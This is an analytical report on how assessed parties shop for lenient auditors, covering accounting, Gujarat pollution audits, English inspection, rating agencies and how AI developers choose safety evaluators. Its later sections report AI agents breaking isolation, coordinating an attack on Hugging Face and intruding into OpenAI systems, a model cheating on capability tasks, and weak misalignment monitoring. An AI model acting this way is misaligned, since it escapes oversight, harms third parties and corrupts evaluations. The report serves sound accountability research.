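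In the 1980s some accounting firms seemed to use audits to win other work. Rietberg describes a small investment company, Biotech Capital, that had been paying $40,000 to $45,000 a year for its audit. It invited bids from four large firms, and the winner charged $12,500. From 1982 to 1984, the eight largest firms' revenue from management consulting grew by 33%, compared with 14% for accounting and auditing. A firm that loses money on an audit may need to keep the client happy so that it buys other services.

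Others, including a commission that the AICPA had set up in 1974 to study the role of auditors, denied that consulting did any harm. Sarbanes-Oxley nevertheless barred auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of accounting systems. The ban arrived together with stronger committees and public inspection, so it is unclear whether the ban contributed to the later fall in shopping. Auditors also still earn the audit fee, which can be reason enough to please an important client.

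### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2004, another accountant reviewed an American audit firm's procedures and a sample of its working papers every three years, and the AICPA published the result. The firm could ask the AICPA to choose the reviewers, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another firm itself. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) examined 1,001 of these reviews, and in 914 of them the firm had picked the reviewing firm itself. Two firms could not review each other, but otherwise a firm could shop for its reviewer.

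Critics thought the system was too cosy. Rietberg complained in 1988 that nearly every firm passed and those that failed faced few penalties. The reviews also focused on whether firms followed proper procedures, while opinion shopping usually depends on judgement.

Hilary and Lennox nevertheless conclude that the reviews gave clients credible new information. In the year after a clean review, audit firms had an average net gain of 3.5% in clients, while firms with a seriously unfavourable review had an average net loss of 6.8%. There was no such pattern in the year before the review came out, and clients reacted to weaknesses that they could not have seen for themselves. A reviewer chosen by the firm it reviews can therefore be useful, even though these reviewers may have missed serious problems. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, so the result depends on a minority.

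The reaction also suggests that the average company wanted a good auditor, but a company that wanted a lenient auditor might have used the same reviews to find one.

For firms that audit public companies, Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these reviews with inspections by the PCAOB. An audit firm can't choose its inspector. Inspection should also make opinion shopping less useful to companies, because it puts pressure on the most lenient auditors and so narrows the differences between audit firms.

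The best test of inspection comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but some governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to give going-concern opinions and to report material weaknesses in internal controls, after allowing for differences in their clients' finances. The difference appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

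American companies seem to shop to avoid these two verdicts, so the finding is encouraging. But Lamoreaux measured how strict auditors were, not whether clients shopped among them. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits. Among distressed American companies, shopping returned to its old level while PCAOB inspections continued.

Inspection also works only if the inspectors are willing to find fault. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes cuts to the PCAOB's staff and resources and suggests the inspection programme is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. It quotes a law firm as saying there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspectors' findings.

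### Limiting when companies can change auditors

Mandatory rotation makes a company replace its auditor after a set number of years, which stops it from keeping a lenient one indefinitely. Since 2016 the European Union has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. The old firm cannot return for four years. The United States requires a new lead audit partner after five years but lets the company keep the same firm.

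Rotation may make an auditor more willing to challenge a client near the end of its term, when it is about to lose the client anyway. But companies still choose their next auditor, so rotation also gives every company a regular opportunity to shop. A company that changes auditors because the auditor's term has ended does not have to explain why, and investors learn less from the change.

New auditors may also be easier to pressure, which would explain why the extra missed warnings at distressed American companies occurred mainly at shoppers that had switched auditors. But those companies mostly chose to switch, and forced changes might have better results.

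Lennox suggests a different limit, a ban on changing auditors late in the year. A company would then have to decide whether to switch before it knew what its current auditor would say. The dismissals that looked like shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. The rule would need exceptions, such as when an auditor resigns in December.

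### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

Public inspection has the strongest evidence because Lamoreaux could compare auditors with and without it, although even that study did not measure opinion shopping. The evidence for audit committees is next strongest. Lennox shows that they tended to object to the right dismissals, but not that they stopped them. The evidence on public notice is weaker, since a fall in the share price gives managers a reason to avoid a visible disagreement but may not stop them from shopping. The other rules are supported mostly by argument, but that is not a reason to discard all of them. Requiring a second assessor to talk to the first, for example, takes little effort and addresses a route to shopping that public notice largely misses.

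| Rank | Safeguard | Main route it blocks | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public inspection of assessors | Finding or keeping a lenient assessor | Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings |
| 2 | Independent audit committees | Dismissing a strict assessor | Committees approved 38% of shopping dismissals and 65% of others |
| 3 | Public notice of changes and disagreements | Dismissing a strict assessor | Share prices fell after disclosed disagreements, but shopping continued |
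| 4 | Bans on contingent fees and other services | None directly, but they reduce catering | Theory and the tax-shelter cases, with no separate test of the audit rules |
| 5 | Duty to consult the current assessor | Sounding out several assessors | No direct test |
| 6 | Mandatory rotation | Keeping a lenient assessor | No direct test, and some evidence that new auditors are easier to pressure |

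## What happens when someone else chooses or pays the assessor?

A regulator can also choose the assessor instead of leaving the choice to the client. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers ran a randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. England has tried having someone other than the client appoint building inspectors and council auditors, and the United States considered doing the same for rating agencies.

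### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the audit experiment. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

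The court's rules were meant to limit the obvious abuses. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

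The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, an example of pooled funding.
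- They fixed the fee in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges did back-checks on a random fifth of the readings, without warning the plant and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

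Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, and those plants' auditors did not expect it. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limits.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes | 29 points | 5 points |

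The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false passes. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the trial.

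### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction.

Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished plants. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution only where a plant expected the board to act on them.

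The average effect depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

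### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plant's choice of auditor. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably have done little alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little might still invent the readings. One paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and report as before. If plants still hired their auditors, the auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

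Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking mattered as well as assignment. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such rise at the other plants. Auditors also became more accurate at plants that hired them if they had recently had a back-check at such a plant.

A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), thought the result was predictable and called the old system "a very bad, even disingenuous, baseline". This is a fair objection to applying the 80% figure elsewhere. Many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers, so a reform that stopped fabrication could have a very large effect. There are fewer false reports to eliminate where clients shop among assessors who honestly disagree.

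### What survived of the reform

The board approved the new system in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and started only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials have no say in who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. The board has kept random assignment; Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the board would again allot auditors by "randomization" that year.

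The back-checks had stopped by 2019, when officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. According to the brief, the board may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have resisted.

In May 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, published a critical review of the scheme. One chapter, *Other important issues*, examines audit reports on 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries. Only six reports estimated the total amount of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the reports. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the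 number of plants the board supervised had more than tripled since 2008.

The state government replied that its limits applied to pollutant concentrations, so auditors had not needed to calculate totals. The review also covered larger plants than the trial and did not measure how many readings were false. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the trial's gains lasted, but it shows that random assignment alone doesn't guarantee thorough audits.

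Other Indian states studied the scheme without copying it. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which environmental auditors "shall" get their assignments at random. But another clause lists audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties. The rules leave the details to later guidelines, so whether owners can still shop for an auditor will depend largely on those guidelines.

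### Building inspectors in England

For decades, builders in England could choose whether the local council or a private inspector checked that their work met the building regulations. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review the system. Her report, *Building a Safer Future* (2018), proposed ending this choice for high-rise homes. The reasoning, much as in Gujarat, was that inspectors who compete for a builder's business have an incentive not to be strict.

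A parliamentary committee wanted to extend the principle that developers should not choose their own inspectors to "a much wider range of buildings", according to BSEE's *LABC welcomes Communities Select Committee findings into building regulations*. LABC, the association of council inspectors, agreed, though its members stood to gain the work.

Grenfell was not a simple case of shopping, because the inspectors who passed the tower's refurbishment worked for the council. Competition may have affected councils too, since Fire Safety Matters' *Panel reports on broken Building Control system* explains that pressure on some councils to run inspection as a commercial service had worsened their conflict of interest. In 2026, the Building Control Independent Panel concluded that if it were designing a system from scratch, "we would not create one that allows dutyholders to choose their own regulator",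 and it recommended ending choice for all buildings in the long term. Hackitt chaired the panel, according to Construction Management's *Building control report proposes changes to broken system*, so its findings don't independently support her view.

Since 2023 a new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has been the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings, mainly residential blocks of at least seven storeys or 18 metres. A developer can't start construction until the regulator approves the plans. It was supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many developers waited more than six months. The regulator was short of qualified inspectors and engineers, and many applications arrived incomplete.

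Developers can no longer leave a slow inspector for a faster one, as they could under the old system, but this explains only part of the delay. The same reform also created a new regulator and required much more evidence before work could begin, which would have slowed approvals even if developers could still pick their inspector.

### Auditors of English councils

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they did not know of any market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor. English councils were an exception, because a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed their auditors until the government abolished it in 2015. Councils can now hire an audit firm themselves or join a national scheme, in which Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) chooses the firm. ICAEW's *Local audit crisis requires urgent attention, warns NAO* (2023) reports that the scheme had 467 members by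 late 2022. These included nearly all councils.

Audits then became extremely late. For 2019–20, 45% of local bodies published audited accounts on time, according to The Independent. For 2020–21, only 9% received their audit opinion on time, according to Local Government Lawyer, and for 2021–22, 12% did. The backlog peaked at 918 opinions in September 2023, according to *After the backstop*, a report by Grant Thornton, one of the audit firms.

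The government eventually set "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish their accounts, whether or not the auditor had finished. This cleared much of the backlog, but more than 200 authorities received at least one disclaimer, meaning that the auditor gave no opinion. For people relying on the accounts, a disclaimer is not much better than no audit. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* warns that a council that receives one may need several years to get back to a clean opinion.

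Central appointment was probably not the main cause. The Audit Commission had also chosen councils' auditors, so that part of the system changed little when it closed. The National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) attributes late reporting to a shortage of qualified staff at audit firms and in councils' finance teams, complicated accounting standards, and higher expectations from the audit regulator. The pandemic made these problems worse. Councils also had less money to prepare their accounts. ACCA, an accountancy body, reports that their core spending power fell by 20% between 2010 and 2019.

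Price is the strongest link between the appointment of auditors and the delays. David Heald, a professor of accounting, told Public Finance (*Quality assurance*, 2025) that the government cut audit fees just as private-sector fees were rising. The Audit Commission's audit staff had gone, so councils depended on private firms, and some qualified firms chose not to do the work. PSAA found an auditor for every member, but with difficulty.

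The researchers in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice the going rate and had more volunteers than they needed. A council that hires its own auditor can offer more money if nobody wants the job, but when a central body sets the fee too low, the mistake affects every council in the scheme. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because too few councils stayed outside the scheme to form a good comparison group.

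### Why rating agencies still compete for issuers

After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign a rating agency to each new structured product, such as a CDO. The issuer could have bought more ratings but could not have avoided the assigned one. Franken was responding to evidence that issuers shopped for ratings and agencies catered to them.

The Senate passed it, but the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the SEC determines is necessary or appropriate", which gave it a good deal of freedom to do nothing. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's report of December 2012 weighed three options:

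- assigning agencies to issuers
- expanding an existing rule that gives other agencies access to the information an issuer provides to the agency it hires, so that they can publish competing ratings
- changing how agencies earn their money.

The report recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the study. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the report made no definitive recommendation on the options. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013, and no assignment system followed.

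The SEC's legal discretion explains how the proposal could lapse, but the proposal also faced real objections. Someone would have to decide which agencies deserved more work, and it can take many years to find out whether a rating was accurate. If the board ignored accuracy, a poor agency would get as many assignments as a good one. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and do less checking themselves. The large agencies opposed the idea, and the SEC could point to less disruptive alternatives. For example, Duflo and colleagues mention that New York's attorney general had already persuaded agencies to accept upfront payment in 2008.

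### What outside appointment fixes and what it costs

When an outside party appoints the assessor, the developer can't sound out several assessors, dismiss a strict one or keep a lenient one. In the invented example with 1,000 AI systems, this reduces the share of unsafe systems among those that pass from 22.4% to 8.7%. Assigned assessors would have to pass about 61% of unsafe systems, instead of 20%, before that share rose back to 22.4%.

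Even when someone else appoints the assessor, a client that sets the scope can leave out the worst evidence, and one that controls publication can hide a bad report. Gujarat's regulator fixed the format of the reports and received them directly, but in each year of the trial about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, a rate similar to that under the old system. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to skip the audit when they could choose their auditor.

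The English cases suggest that the largest practical problem is having enough qualified assessors. If they are scarce, someone has to pay enough to attract them, and clients with no alternative have to wait. Both effects could be severe in a field with only a few hundred specialists. The appointing body may then face pressure to accept quicker and shallower assessments, which would undo some of the benefit of independent appointment.

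An assessor that gets its next assignment regardless of the quality of its work also has less reason to do it well. During the trial, Gujarat addressed this by checking a fifth of the readings and paying for accuracy. This works well for a chimney because a second team can measure the same pollutant a few days later. Assessors could repeat many capability tests on an AI model in the same way, but rechecking a judgement that catastrophe is unlikely would only produce another judgement.

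Paying assessors more when they agree with the back-checker could do harm in such cases, since they would earn more by guessing the back-checker's opinion than by giving their own. Reviewing the assessors' reasoning and evidence might be safer, though it would take scarce experts away from assessments.

Assessors also need time to understand a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in fields like financial auditing should last longer than a year, so that auditors don't have to keep starting over. Longer assignments give the client more time to win the assessor over, though the client still could not promise to renew the contract.

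Finally, clients may try to influence the body that appoints assessors. This could be worse than ordinary shopping, because a client that captures one appointing body can affect every assessment. Random assignment by software gives officials less room for favours, but somebody still decides who is on the list, what they earn and whether anyone checks their work. PSAA, for instance, was set up by the Local Government Association, which represents the councils whose auditors PSAA appoints. Those councils pay the audit fees and have an interest in keeping them low, though this does not mean that PSAA chose lenient auditors. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, but the board never hired the back-checkers, so the problem did not arise.

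## How are AI safety assessors chosen today, and do developers already get favourable ones?

Leading AI developers choose their own safety assessors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. The best-known assessors won't take developers' money, but they need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models. The developer usually also has a say in the scope of the assessment and in what the assessor can publish. A developer that wanted a favourable verdict could probably improve its chances more by bargaining over those terms than by looking for a lenient assessor.

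### Who assesses the leading developers

METR, the most prominent assessor, measures what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can do, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with. Apollo Research and SecureBio cover narrower risks. Government institutes in Britain and Singapore also test models, and commercial firms have begun to compete for the work.

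A newer group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026. Its head, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is a think tank that runs pilot audits to show what is possible and does not plan to become a regular auditor.

The developer decides which assessors to invite. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose the timing and depth of outside assessments that are most likely to produce useful results, and its member companies want different things from them. Government institutes don't rely on developers for money, but they too have generally needed developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

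Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer or depending on it financially. Anthropic still judges who meets these criteria. One of its evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is much too big to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money from that work, which raises a worry similar to the one about audit firms that sold consulting to their audit clients.

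OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on designing tests, but it does not explain how OpenAI picks evaluators, whether it pays them or who can stop them from publishing. It asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least one test through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Models usually do better with good tools, so this request makes the tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability, even though it may look like interference.

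### Who pays them

Donations provide most of METR's funding. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its earlier policy was looser; Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, but it has accepted donations from other employees and from former employees. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of its funding. An employee who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in lenient audits, though someone who donates to an auditing institute probably doesn't want them.

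Both organisations accept free use of developers' models, usually as credits. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits in one investigation in the summer of 2026, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire basic audit costs. But METR can't pay salaries with credits, and it used these to study OpenAI's own agents. It could probably afford to lose them, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

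Barnes also listed a less visible conflict of interest. Several developers gave METR free access for its general research, even when it was not evaluating one of their models. A developer that took offence at a report could withdraw that access without cancelling any contract.

Some assessors do charge developers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it does so to avoid subsidising private companies, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. The concern about subsidies is reasonable, because METR's donors are paying for checks on some of the world's richest companies. But charging fees gives an assessor the same conflict of interest as an auditor.

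### Who can stop them from publishing

Developers used to have almost complete control over what assessors could disclose. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR asked people not to describe those models as audited. Some later agreements let METR write reports but required it to submit them for approval.

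The terms still vary a good deal. The table compares four METR engagements from 2026: METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*; *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026); *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

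| Engagement | What the assessors could examine | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, February–March | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not reject the report |
| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, July–August | Evidence on seven agreed questions, within dates set by OpenAI | Redact any non-public information |
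| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact any part or block the review |
| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but METR could say whether this mattered |

Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's before the November assessment. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the team has six members who work on company hardware, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

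But even without a veto, a developer can remove most of the key evidence. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible because the assessment was about how Anthropic uses AI to do research. Readers still have to trust METR's account of how the evidence supports its conclusions.

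Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If a passage describes a weakness in the company's monitoring, the company may have a good security reason to remove it and also prefer that readers not see it.

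### What scarcity does to the bargaining

The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can assess advanced models rigorously and securely. One reason is the range of skills the work requires. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role.

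Scarcity normally gives sellers more bargaining power. A developer that has promised to use an outside evaluator but finds only one or two that the public would trust may have to accept their terms. The pledge to the White House to hire outside auditors should strengthen assessors' position further. This bargaining power may partly explain why METR's publication rights have improved, though developers also came under more public pressure in 2026.

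But assessors depend on developers for access, which no donor can supply. METR says in its reports on OpenAI and on the four companies that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers. One reader of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was true while outside assessment was voluntary, because a developer that fell out with METR could publish its own tests instead.

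The shortage of qualified assessors also changes how a developer could shop. If only two are available, the developer can't easily try five in turn, as in the invented example with 1,000 AI systems. But it can still ask a respected assessor to answer a narrower question or to leave something out of the published report.

### Do developers publish only the good results?

The best-known AI example comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on general ability rather than safety by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. As MINT Research notes, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. A developer could publish its best score and withhold the others.

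If 27 equally good variants had scores that differed only by chance, following a bell curve, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average. Meta's variants were presumably not equally good, and a company may reasonably pick its best model. But readers couldn't tell how much of the score was luck unless they knew about the other 26. Meta had also tuned the variant behind Llama 4's high ranking for conversation, and did not release it. The leaderboard's operators denied favouring any developer.

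New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The other 373 may not have used such a tool, or they may have ignored the law. Some may have decided that the law did not apply to them after seeing a bad result, which would be selective disclosure. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Some audits are therefore probably missing because employers ignored the law, but nobody knows how many employers hid a bad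 result.

The evidence on frontier developers mostly concerns their opportunity to shop for favourable assessments. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's model from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published an account of the method without any safety score. Because they had agreed in advance who would receive the result, withholding it was not selective, but the public learned nothing from the test about how safe the model was.

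The *Frontier Risk Report* left a larger gap because any company could withdraw, for any reason, before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked METR's private findings and left. METR offered this option to persuade companies to try an unfamiliar process, and acknowledges that the pilot did not provide robust accountability.

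### Do they narrow the scope?

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired an outside firm to audit the software for bias. In January 2021 it announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised. Engler (2021) read the audit and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* that it supported a much smaller claim. The audit covered one use of the product and did not examine the facial analysis for which critics had attacked the company. The auditor may have done this work well, but HireVue's announcement gave the impression that the audit was broader than it was.

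The most important recent case involves OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate.

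The agreed scope had seven questions, including what the agents did, how they worked together, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

The investigation's omission of training was serious, because anyone who wants to know whether later models will behave the same way needs to know what training taught them. According to MINT Research, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. Wijk and colleagues also mention an OpenAI researcher who pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from each other. The investigators could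 not follow this up.

On 28 July, METR called for independent investigations of incidents like the Hugging Face one and set out what they should examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI the next day excluded that question.

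The narrow scope can be explained innocently. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, but it invited the investigators back twice, once to answer their questions and run more experiments, and once after they complained that their data was incomplete. In total, they got six days and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI itself also published the damaging finding about training, which it is unlikely to have done if it had narrowed the scope to hide that finding.

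The case therefore shows how much a developer can control by setting the scope, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was shopping for a favourable verdict. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation after demanding "extremely restrictive terms". This seems partly fair, because readers who heard only that outsiders had investigated would probably assume that the investigators had looked at the cause.

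### Do they sound out, drop or keep assessors for their verdicts?

There seems to be no clear public case of a frontier developer dropping an assessor, or declining to renew its contract, because of a harsh verdict. There is also no good public evidence that a developer has consulted several assessors and hired the most lenient.

This is only slightly reassuring, because an AI developer can drop an evaluator without announcing it, and the evaluator might keep quiet in the hope of being invited back. The FDA relied too heavily on a similar lack of reports when it concluded that researchers rarely shopped among ethics boards.

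Honest assessors can disagree. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time they would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. An assessor who was less strict about cheating would have published a figure about twice as high. A developer trying to show that its model was not dangerous would prefer the lower figure, and one trying to impress customers might prefer the higher.

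Keeping a lenient assessor is even harder to detect, because from outside it looks like an ordinary long relationship. Anthropic has used METR for at least a year and now gives METR staff a place to work inside the company. Chiodo warned Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were reacting to Amodei's proposal in September, before METR's team had started, so they were predicting a problem. Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, which is hard to give them without some of this risk.

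### Do assessors hold back?

METR has been unusually open about the pressure on it. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it says that the need to preserve relationships with companies influenced the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

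Wijk and colleagues make a similar admission about OpenAI. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

In both cases, METR stands by its conclusions. The behaviour it admits to is milder than rating agencies' catering to issuers, but its admissions are more direct than most evidence from other fields because the assessor itself says that the relationship affected what it wrote. Leaving out comparisons also matters, because a relying party who wants to know which developer is most careful would find them more useful than almost anything else in such a report.

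### Unwelcome verdicts that developers let through

If developers had successfully shopped for favourable assessors, those assessors would rarely publish serious criticism. METR criticised Anthropic repeatedly in 2026.

In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about the danger of a catastrophe from AI models automating research. METR updated its review after Anthropic planned changes to the report, and published both versions with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can therefore learn more about this disagreement than investors usually learn about one between a company and its auditor.

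The October review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

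Anthropic could have blocked this unfavourable review or cut its most damaging passages, but it did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. This is the best single piece of evidence against opinion shopping.

There are two reasons for caution. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, so a veto would have been very embarrassing. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. A developer can tolerate a critic who says that its reasoning is poor but its models are probably safe for now. A finding that the risk was high and the developer should delay a release would be a much harder test.

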